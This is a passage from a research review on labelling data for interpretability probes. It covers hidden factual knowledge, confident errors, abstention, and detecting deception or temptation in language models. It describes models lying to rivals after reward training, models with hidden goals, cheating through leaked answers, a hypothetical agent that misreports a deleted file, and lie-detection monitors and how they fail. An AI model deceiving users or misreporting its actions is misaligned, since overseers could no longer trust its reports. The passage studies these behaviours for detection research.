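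Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reversed their conclusion after testing a stronger baseline. *Correctness Is a Direction* used fifty labelled questions to find a direction in the activations that picked out correct answers, and reported that it beat the model's probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on science and general-knowledge tests. The baseline scored the text of each option without first showing the model the list, so different wordings of an answer could compete for probability, as Holtzman and colleagues described. The October 2026 version, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, covered 12 models and added queries that listed the options by letter. The best of these queries beat the direction in all 36 comparisons on knowledge tests. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, was the exception. At least for multiple-choice questions, researchers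 who claim that a model has hidden knowledge need to show that a probe beats the best available query.

### Hidden factual knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues made that requirement part of their definition. Take a question q, a set of correct answers, a set of plausible wrong ones, and any score S that rates an answer using information from the model. Knowledge according to S is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

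K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, wrong)) / (number of pairs)

This is close to an AUROC computed within a single question. If K is 1, the score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score that uses its internal activity gives a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin.

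One example is asking Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct | Sequence probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
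| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight, but it scores every answer below 0.5. K depends only on the order of the scores, so it can indicate full knowledge even when the probe, used as a yes-or-no classifier, would label every answer wrong.

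The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and had a different language model grade them. They added the correct answer when it had not come up, which was the case for 64% of questions. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state after the model had read the question and a candidate answer. It gave a higher K than sequence probability, length-normalised sequence probability and P(True) in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the output scores, so researchers who must label facts from the output would do better here to ask the model whether an answer is correct than to use the probability of producing it.

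For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure is 7.2% if the correct answer must also have a probability below 0.01. A rule based on the model's own answers would label all these facts "unknown", and more samples would hardly help.

How the researchers trained the probe bears directly on the choice of labels. A common approach is to let the model answer many questions and train the probe to tell right answers from wrong ones. But models mostly answer correctly when they know the fact and wrongly when they don't:

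| | Model knows the fact | Model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | Common | Rare (lucky guess) |
| Answer is wrong | Rare (slip) | Common |

A probe trained on such data could succeed by detecting whether the model knows the fact, even if it could not tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained only on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. They did not test whether the usual approach would have caused this problem in their data.

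Their design may have its own bias, because every correct answer in the training pairs matched the dataset's wording. The answers that the researchers added by hand matched it too, so the probe may have learned to favour that style, which might explain some of the 9%. The correct answers in the training pairs were also the likely ones, but likelihood can't explain the 9%, because a probe that had learned only likelihood would have ranked an answer the model never produced near the bottom. The study also tried only three output scores, whereas the definition requires the probe to beat every possible one. Armstrong and colleagues' reversal shows how much a better query can matter, although their questions were multiple-choice and this study's were open-ended.

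### Confident errors on known facts

In the opposite failure, the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence although it knows the right one. Showing this requires separate evidence that the model knows the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, got this evidence by changing the prompt. They first asked each question plainly, after three worked examples, and counted the fact as known if the greedy answer and five answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 were all correct. Then they put the same question into a longer prompt, such as one in which a child asks for help with a school project, or a slightly misspelt one in which two students prepare for a test. They kept the known facts that the model now got wrong, after discarding 10% to 45% of these errors because the answers might have been only synonyms or near-matches of the right ones.

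Researchers measured models' confidence in their wrong answers using first-token probability, the margin between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they used the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a balanced sample. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as confident. Chat models were more confident in their errors. About 20% of Mistral 7B's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of its instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

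These errors recurred across the two prompts more often than chance would predict. Of the TriviaQA facts on which Mistral made a confident error under at least one prompt, 28% had a confident error under both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to more prompts, including some that ask for accurate answers. The three models tested gave wrong answers about 4% to 14% of the facts they knew. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The models were confident in 9% to 43% of their wrong answers.

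Such cases are rare in absolute numbers. Of a thousand TriviaQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B knows the answers to about 660 by the six-answer test and gets about 35 of those wrong when asked to be truthful. If 9% to 43% of these errors are confident, there are 3 to 15 such questions. They would have little effect on the labels in a general study but a large effect on a study of errors. A probability rule would correctly label these facts as known, though for the wrong reason, while a rule based on whether this one answer is correct would label them as unknown.

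The labels depend on the six-answer test, which leaves few doubtful cases. Fewer than 6% of facts had between one and five correct answers. This may be partly because the low temperature makes samples more alike. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of two single-token answers change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.84 and 0.16.

To check the labels, Simhi and colleagues steered the model by adding the difference between its average activations on correct and on wrong answers. They reasoned that steering adds no facts, so it should help only where the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. This supports the split between the groups, but it is weak evidence about any single fact because most errors on known facts stayed wrong. The difference could also arise because the model had just answered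 the known facts correctly under a slightly different prompt, so a small change in activations may have been enough to produce the right answer, whether or not that counts as knowledge. The unknown facts, which the model never answered correctly in six attempts, probably include some like the 9% that Gekhman and colleagues found.

### Recall or truth

If models can be confidently wrong, a probe that predicts correctness may be detecting something that only correlates with correctness. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that the probe detects the recall of associations. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" incorrectly, and its internal activity may look much the same in both cases.

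They tested this on 12,293 facts from Wikidata with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the words that name the subject, so that later tokens could not draw on them, and measured how far the output probabilities moved. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, and otherwise unassociated. Llama had 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then measured how well different signals separated correct answers from each kind of error in Llama:

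| Signal | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token, last layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A probability label would therefore work fairly well if all errors were unassociated, but no better than chance if all were associated. The proportion of associated errors depends on the questions. About 1% of Llama's errors were associated among the least popular subjects, compared with 29% among the most popular. A researcher who asks mainly about famous people and places should expect the "known" group to contain a larger number of confident errors.

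The evidence does not fully support the conclusion that hidden states reflect recall rather than truth. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity in attention between associated errors and correct answers partly results from their labelling method. They reply that two interventions not used for labelling, disturbing the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, also strongly affected both groups. But their selection of associated errors may also favour confident ones, because blocking the subject can shift a concentrated probability distribution further than one that is already spread out. That would help explain why probability fails on these errors.

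The probe's 0.69 is also consistent with it detecting some information about truth, or at least something that probability lacks. Gorbett and colleagues' probes also suggest this, since they beat confidence on the confident half of TruthfulQA. Gekhman and colleagues' result is harder to explain by recall alone, because they compared answers to the same question, and a strong association with the subject could favour several of those answers. In the Volvo example, the association favoured BMW, but the probe still ranked BMW low. These results don't show that the extra signal is large or that it works across topics.

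In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied where in a network knowledge and confidence arise. They trained a P(IK) probe to predict how many of 32 sampled answers would be correct. They then disabled parts of eight models, or corrupted the input and restored the original activity in one place at a time. Changes that affected a model's accuracy mostly affected the probe's output too, which suggests that on recall questions the same parts of the network produce both knowledge and confidence. That would explain why confidence is often a usable label for knowledge. However, when they traced individual questions, they left out those on which the model was confidently wrong, because no part of the network could be said to contribute to a correct answer. The traces therefore don't cover these cases, in which confidence doesn't match knowledge.

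A smaller mismatch appeared where the question contained its own answer. For a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the activity at the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the correct answer less likely.

### Abstention

Some studies treat a refusal to answer as a sign that a model doesn't know the answer, but training can change when a model refuses without changing what it knows. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests reward guessing. If so, models will answer many questions they know nothing about. Training a model to refuse can also make it refuse the wrong questions. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those with associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so a label based on refusals would mark those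 known facts as unknown.

An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct compared abstention with an internal sign that a question has no answer. It used the 3,369 questions of the SelfAware dataset. About 70% are answerable and come from existing tests such as TriviaQA. The rest are unanswerable, for example because they are subjective or concern the future. The experimenters recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt in all 32 layers. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, then classified each reply as an answer or an abstention.

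A linear probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% by layer 15, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. Probes for correct abstention reached at most 74.1%. Along the direction separating the two kinds of question, the unanswerable questions that the model answered were slightly further towards the unanswerable side than those it abstained on, though the two groups overlapped heavily. A stronger internal sign of unanswerability therefore does not by itself explain why the model abstained.

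The abstention labels are weak because the experimenters checked the small judge on only 15 randomly chosen replies, though they agreed with it on all of them. A judge that was wrong 18% of the time would pass that check about once in twenty tries, and would mislabel about 600 of the 3,369 replies. That many errors would also lower any abstention probe's score, so part of the gap between 97.4% and 74.1% could come from the judge.

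Reading the result as a separation between abstention and knowledge is also a stretch, because this model may not be able to answer every answerable question. By the judge's count, the model abstained on 27% of the answerable questions, slightly more than on the unanswerable ones. Some of those abstentions may have been correct admissions of ignorance, but confirming this would require checking what the model knew about each question. The 97.4% may partly reflect style, since the two kinds of question came from different sources and a probe could learn to recognise the wording of hypothetical or subjective questions.

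## Labelling deception

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, so a researcher who wants to label lies first needs a label for belief. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is some other colour. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words as a reflex. The definition also requires the model to know that it is lying when it lies, whereas some other studies require only that a contrary belief appear in some context.

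Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This excludes mistakes, hallucinations and false statements that are not meant to mislead. It can include true statements, since an accurate summary that mentions only a loan applicant's weaknesses may mislead a lender.

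A statement alone doesn't show what the model believes, so most studies infer the belief from the model's output in another context. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly under typical question-answering prompts. Cooney and colleagues use the same rule in their tests of prompted lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) elicits a model's beliefs separately and checks whether the model's statements under pressure are consistent with them. All of these labels are proxies for knowledge and can be wrong. For example, if the model guessed correctly in the neutral context, its later wrong answer will count as a lie although it never had a belief to contradict.

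The problem is worse when the second context is easier than the first. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), Wu, Du and colleagues looked for deception on ordinary prompts and treated a model's answer to a simpler follow-up question as its belief. Their scores for deceptive behaviour and deceptive intention both rose as the questions got longer, and they read the strong correlation between the two as evidence against simple error. However, difficulty could have raised both scores, because a model that fails a long question and passes a short one may have been unable to work out the long one.

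### Twenty models told to lie

A confidence filter can remove some of these false beliefs. In the 20-model study, *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, the researchers kept only statements about science that the model judged correctly with a score above 0.85. They then told the model to answer either honestly or "in a lying manner".

Suppose a model knows 80 of 100 such statements and guesses on the other 20. It will judge about 90 correctly, about 10 of them by luck. Without a confidence filter, roughly one in nine of its apparent lies would reverse a guess. If the model spreads its probability evenly when it guesses, a threshold of 0.85 removes all 10 lucky guesses. With the filter, a wrong answer under the lying instruction probably does not come from ignorance, but the filter can't remove guesses that the model makes with high confidence.

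The filter also excludes some real lies. If a model holds a common misconception, its sincere answer is wrong and the filter drops the statement, although the model could still lie about it by saying something true. The filter also drops statements the model believes with only moderate confidence, so the results may not apply to lies about uncertain matters.

Lying developed in three stages inside the models. In Llama 2 7B, the activations for the honest and lying instructions moved apart around layer 8 or 9. True and false statements separated around layer 13 or 14, under both instructions. For each instruction, the researchers took the direction from the average true statement to the average false one. In the third stage, these two directions started out parallel, became perpendicular, and ended up opposite. A Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters never lied when told to, and its two directions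 stayed almost parallel through the last layer. Across all 20 models, progress through the third stage reliably predicted whether a model could lie, and steering reduced lying effectively only in the layers where that stage took place.

In the late layers, a true statement under the honest instruction looks like a false statement under the lying one, and both lead to the answer "true". A probe trained there only on honest answers would therefore rank the statements backwards when the model lies. The researchers could see this reversal because they recorded the model under both instructions.

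It is doubtful that these models deceived anyone, since the user had asked for false answers. Llama 2 70B agreed that Death Valley is the highest point in the United States, then said it was being sarcastic and called the statement false. The study scored only the first few tokens, so a reply like this would count as a lie. The labels are good evidence that a model gave an answer it had reason to consider wrong, but they are no evidence that it intended to mislead.

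### Labels taken from instructions

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published widely discussed deception probes trained on labels that came entirely from instructions. They paired system prompts that ask for honesty with system prompts that ask for deception, and trained a linear probe to predict which kind the model had received. They wrote the model's replies themselves, using true facts, so the training data contain no lies and "deceptive" means only that the prompt asked for deception. According to Cooney and colleagues, each fact stops five words before its end, and the probe reads the last five remaining tokens.

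The probes nevertheless transferred well to other scenarios in which models deceived strategically. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives their AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The method scores each reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all ordinary replies and used the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. Correcting the threshold reduced detection on the roleplaying dataset from 96% to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

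The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which involve no threshold, but it shows that an AUROC is a poor guide to detection at a low false-alarm rate. In a starker case, the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, yet it caught 56.8% of the positive cases when the threshold allowed 2% false positives on neutral turns, and only 18.9% at 1%. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts Gemini had produced, so it could not have detected the internal state of the model that wrote the falsehoods. Much of the signal must have come from the transcripts themselves.

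How good an instruction is as a label for lying depends on how often the model obeys. Let d_H be the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction, and d_D the share under the deceptive one. If half the examples have each instruction, Jayabahu shows that the instruction and the lie agree on a share γ of the examples:

γ = ½ [(1 − d_H) + d_D]

This holds for questions with two possible answers, when the deceptive instruction actually calls for a lie. Jayabahu measured the rates in a game that gives models a reason to mislead a rival. Gemma 2 9B obeyed a direct instruction every time, so γ was 1. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was 0.785. When the deceptive instruction was only a hint, Gemma lied 3.8% of the time and γ was 0.519, so the instruction was almost useless as a label for lying.

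If the model always obeys (γ = 1), the label is accurate, but the data cannot show whether a probe detects the lie or the instruction. Jayabahu trained probes on inserted replies that stated no value and therefore could not be false. The probes still separated the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when tested on new trials with new wordings. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness, writing that their probe partly depends on whether "the scenario [is] deception related".

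An advantage of their design is that the researchers choose the reply, so they can keep its content the same under both instructions. This prevents the probe from succeeding by recognising false sentences. The case for the probes rests more on their transfer to other scenarios than on the training labels, but that transfer has limits. When Cooney and colleagues tried probes of this kind on models trained to conceal a belief that the researchers had verified, balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, close to chance.

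The wording of the instructions also matters. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance, far more than the training data, the layer or the method of combining tokens. Two researchers who both label their examples "deceptive" may therefore train probes for quite different properties.

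### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Even when every label is correct, it can be unclear what a probe has found. Jayabahu shows this with a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1). The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. On each trial the prompt also assigns a letter to each value, and the model answers with one letter.

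Suppose the bit is 1, and the code is L for 0 and K for 1. Jayabahu records four labels:

| Label | What it records | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer that the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The model's actual answer, translated back into a bit | depends on the model | depends on the model |

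Because the letters change from trial to trial, a probe can't predict the bit by predicting the letter. But truth and action are equal on every ally trial. A probe trained on those trials to predict the truth therefore gets the same inputs and labels as one trained to predict the prescribed answer, and the two probes are identical. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The same problem arises when knowledge and confidence coincide on every example.

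On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Exchanging the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4 to two rival trials where the bit is 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 to two where it is 0. Only one of the four pairs is in the right order for truth, an AUROC of 0.25. The other three are in the right order for the prescribed answer, an AUROC of 0.75. With ties counted as half, the two AUROCs always sum to one:

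AUROC(action) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

The probe may have learned the prescribed answer, so a score far below 0.5 doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

Jayabahu's remedy is mixed fitting, which trains the probe to predict the secret bit on ally and rival trials together. The bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can reproduce that rule, so a linear probe that succeeds on both kinds of trial must use other information about the bit.

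The main test used Gemma 2 9B after reinforcement learning that rewarded true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The model gave a false answer on every rival trial. The next table compares it with some of the other models. All the probes use last-layer activations from just before the model answers, and the AUROCs measure how well the probes identify the truth on held-out rival trials.

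| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Mixed fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded (mean of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.006 is an almost perfect reverse ranking, so the first probe had clearly detected something related to the bit. The ally-trained probes ranked the rival trials correctly in the middle layers and reversed only in later layers, much as the truth directions did in the 20-model study.

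The last two models did not invert the bit. Each gave rivals the same value on every trial, so its answer was false whenever the bit had the other value. This happened about half the time, so their rates of false answers suggest that they deceived rivals on about half the trials. The prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth, so the algebra holds for these models too, but it only fixes the sum of the two AUROCs and doesn't determine which is high. Splitting the false answers by the value of the bit identifies such models.

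Output confidence does not predict which probes invert either. Jayabahu measured the average entropy over the two legal answers on rival trials and found that it did not order the models by their probe results. An instructed Mistral 7B had lower entropy than an instructed Llama 3.1 8B (0.252 against 0.283), but the probe's AUROC was 0.970 for Mistral and 0.080 for Llama. Mistral answered allies correctly only 53% of the time, which confounds the comparison.

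The gain from mixed fitting may come at least partly from having more training data. The mixed probes trained on 700 examples and the ally-trained ones on about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The mixed probes also needed rival trials with known answers, which are not available to someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying.

A more basic limit is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers it may be reading a copy of the prompt that the model has carried forward. Carrying a copy forward is "knowing the truth" only in a weak sense. In a harder version, the model had to work the bit out, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. With an instructed Gemma 2 9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying.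 But no model in the harder version reliably lied to rivals while answering allies correctly, so that version has no counterpart to the near-zero scores in the table.

A bit that a probe can read also doesn't have to influence the answer. When Jayabahu steered the rewarded Gemma model along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Stronger steering changed answers in Qwen 2.5 14B, but it may have simply favoured one answer regardless of the truth.

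Studies that filter by confidence are especially prone to aliasing. On honest prompts, the truth and the model's answer differ only when the model makes a mistake, and a filter that keeps only confident, correct answers removes every mistake. A researcher who trains a truth probe on the remaining honest examples can't tell from them whether the probe tracks the truth or the model's answer. Adding examples in which the model lies makes the two differ again, provided the labels record what is true rather than what the model said.

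### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare prompts, models or stages of training by training a new probe for each. If the scores differ, the model's internal representation may have changed, or the new probe may have learned a different direction. To separate these two explanations, Jayabahu used 15 system prompts that told Llama 3.1 8B how to treat rivals. Jayabahu trained a probe on one of them, the reference prompt, and kept it fixed. For each of the other 14, Jayabahu compared this fixed probe with one refitted on that prompt's ally trials.

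The frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials, while those of the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted scores alone would suggest that some prompts invert the representation of truth. The gap was largest for one prompt, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified the held-out ally trials perfectly, so the usual validation did not reveal the problem. Two prompts produced almost the same rate of lying, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

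A refitted probe sometimes works better than a frozen one. When Jayabahu took a mixed probe from the game with a stated bit and applied it to the version where Gemma had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. The information was present, but in a direction that the frozen probe did not use. Reporting both scores lets a reader distinguish a change in the model from a change in the probe. If only the refitted score falls, the fitting is the likelier cause.

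### Reflex, roleplay and changed beliefs

In Jayabahu's game, the researcher specifies both the truth and the lie. Smith and colleagues argue that outside such games, researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, and give three reasons why labels go wrong.

Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. If researchers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, its behaviour seems closer to the opossum's. The model has learned a response to a name, and probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. Whether a detector catches this behaviour may therefore not show whether it can catch strategic deception.

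The best reply is to change what the target believes and see whether the model adapts. Smith and colleagues use the example of a dog that whines at the door in order to play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. For a model, the equivalent test uses closely related prompts that vary what the user already knows. This is slow, but it tests for the adaptation that distinguishes a strategy from a reflex.

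Written reasoning makes deception easier to label, since a model that states its plan to mislead someone leaves little doubt. For example, when *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes on models trained to have a hidden goal, it keeps only lies whose reasoning shows that goal. However, labelling this way counts any deception the model does not write down as honest, so the labels cannot show whether a detector finds deception in general or only deception stated in the reasoning.

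Roleplay causes a second kind of doubtful label. One MASK scenario casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and is the only person who knows about a security incident. When the President asks whether everything is secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro answers yes, but it also describes its character's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues think the model is writing fiction, in which case it misleads nobody. They also had four Google models rate how likely such prompts were to occur in real use. All except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users.

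MASK is meant to measure how readily a model lies overall, and an overall measure tolerates some doubtful cases better than a set of individual labels does. The plausibility test is also imperfect, because asking whether a scenario is realistic may itself prompt the suspicion that it isn't. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a detector of deceptive roleplay might still be useful in practice. Studying models that use tools is a stronger answer, because their actions can contradict their words. If an agent deletes a file and then reports that the file is intact, the deletion is better evidence of what information the agent had than another statement would be.

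Sometimes the model is following an instruction rather than playing a part. In an early version of the Harm Pressure dataset, a prompt contained a multiple-choice question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to obstruct the user, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit.

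Errors in the answer key can also cause honest answers to be labelled as lies. Cooney and colleagues used a model without refusal training to check Llama 3.3 70B's Harm Pressure answers. The checking model disagreed with the key on 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. It makes mistakes too, but if none of that 34% were lies, all the honest labels were correct, and the activations did not reveal which labels were wrong, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only 0.83 on this dataset.

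The third reason is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. When they gave it characters from MASK and then told it to stop roleplaying, it nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest statement, but a researcher who knows that Gemini normally identifies itself correctly would label it a lie.

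Smith and colleagues tested whether Gemini was merely obeying its system prompt by telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen, and by giving it less plausible identities. Simple obedience should have produced the same persistence in both cases, but neither test showed it. This supports their reading, though it does not rule out that the model treats a flat statement as a firmer instruction than a request to pretend.

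The same doubt applies to every study that infers a model's belief from its answer to a neutral prompt, including the 20-model study. For "the Earth is 4.54 billion years old", a single instruction to lie is unlikely to change what the model believes, so the neutral answer is a reasonable label. It is a much weaker label for claims about the model itself, or about a situation that only the prompt describes. Asking again in the deceptive context does not settle what the model believes, because a model that is keeping up a lie will repeat it. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model believes something contrary to what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers are limited to lies they can already detect in some other way. A partial solution is to look for behaviour that depends on the belief without mentioning it. If a model denies knowing the user's gender but consistently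 picks feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, the translations are better evidence of its belief than the denial.

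## Labelling temptation and other inclinations a model does not act on

Temptation here means an internal pull towards an action that the model does not take. It gives researchers less to label than deception does, since a deception study at least starts from a false statement. A model that weighed blackmail and rejected it may write the same polite email as one that never considered it.

Temptation has no settled operational definition. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) relied on first-person admissions. These rose from 6 of 14 when the question described an impossible task to 6 of 8 when it asked the model to assume human impulses, but the second question nearly supplies the answer. Researchers usually use the probability of the bad option, which they either read from the model's next-token probabilities or estimate as the share of sampled replies that choose it. Jones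 and colleagues call that share the prompt's elicitation probability. It is suitable for forecasting how often a model will misbehave, which is their aim, but in a study of temptation it also has to represent an inclination toward the bad option.

### Four readings of a probability of 0.4

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in *Think Before You Lie*. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager will cost the user a raise. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to option B, accepting the praise. At least four states are consistent with that number, but only conflict, in which the model represents strong reasons on both sides, fits the definition of temptation. The model may instead represent hardly any reasons on either side (indifference), it may have misread the scenario and taken the analysis for the user's own,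 or it may lean towards a particular letter whatever the option says.

Conflict and indifference look alike because the probability depends only on a difference. In the Thurstonian model, a standard way of turning choices into scores, each option has a utility μ, and

P(choose A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 0.4 corresponds to a difference of −0.25. An option with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 10.25 gets the same score as one with no benefit and a cost of 0.25.

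Changing the prompt can separate the four states:

| State behind the 0.4 | Raise the bad option's benefit | Swap the letters | Paraphrase | Remove the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Rises | Little change | Little change | Falls towards 0 |
| Indifference | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Misreading | Unpredictable | Little change | Changes once the wording is clear | Unpredictable |
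| Letter preference | Little change | Becomes 0.6 | Little change | Little change |

Real models will often mix these states. Suppose that swapping the letters lowers the probability of accepting the praise from 0.4 (log-odds −0.41) to 0.1 (log-odds −2.20). If the effects of the letter and the content add in log-odds, averaging the two values cancels the letter's effect and leaves −1.30, or a probability of 0.21. In that case, about half of the apparent inclination of 0.4 came from the letter.

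The order of the options also needs to be varied, since Yuan and colleagues found that models favour whichever option comes last. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) draws two random letters for each pair of items, presents the pair in both orders, and repeats this with several wordings of the prompt.

Paraphrasing is the least specific of the four tests. When the probabilities are near 0.5, a small effect of wording can change which option is more likely, even if the model has understood the scenario. Researchers should therefore compare the probabilities, not just the top answers, and ask the model separately what happened in the scenario.

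*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) identifies cheating by removing its benefit. It labels a response as cheating if the response earns its reward only while a loophole exists, for instance if a model that copied a leaked answer fails once the leaked answer is wrong. That label applies to an action the model took. For temptation, which the model does not act on, the corresponding test is whether the probability of the bad option drops once that option no longer brings a benefit.

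### Labels from sampled outcomes

Another approach is to run one prompt many times and label each run by what the model did. A probe on the prompt's activations can't predict these labels. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so every run has the same activations through the last prompt token. The probe therefore gives every run the same score, and its AUROC for predicting which run goes wrong is 0.5. The runs differ only because later tokens are sampled at random. Runs in which the model refrains start from the same state as runs in which it acts, so the outcome can't show that the model was more tempted at the outset in one group.

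Once the sampled texts diverge, a probe can find differences between the model's activations, but these may reflect what the model has already written. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for the token position where Llama 3.2 3B's activations best separated runs that reached a given answer from runs that did not. In their main example, accuracy peaked at about 80% near the end of the text, where the answer had probably already appeared.

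Written reasoning can still reveal the answer without the sentence that announces it. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) removed such sentences and found that the remaining text predicted the answer almost as well.

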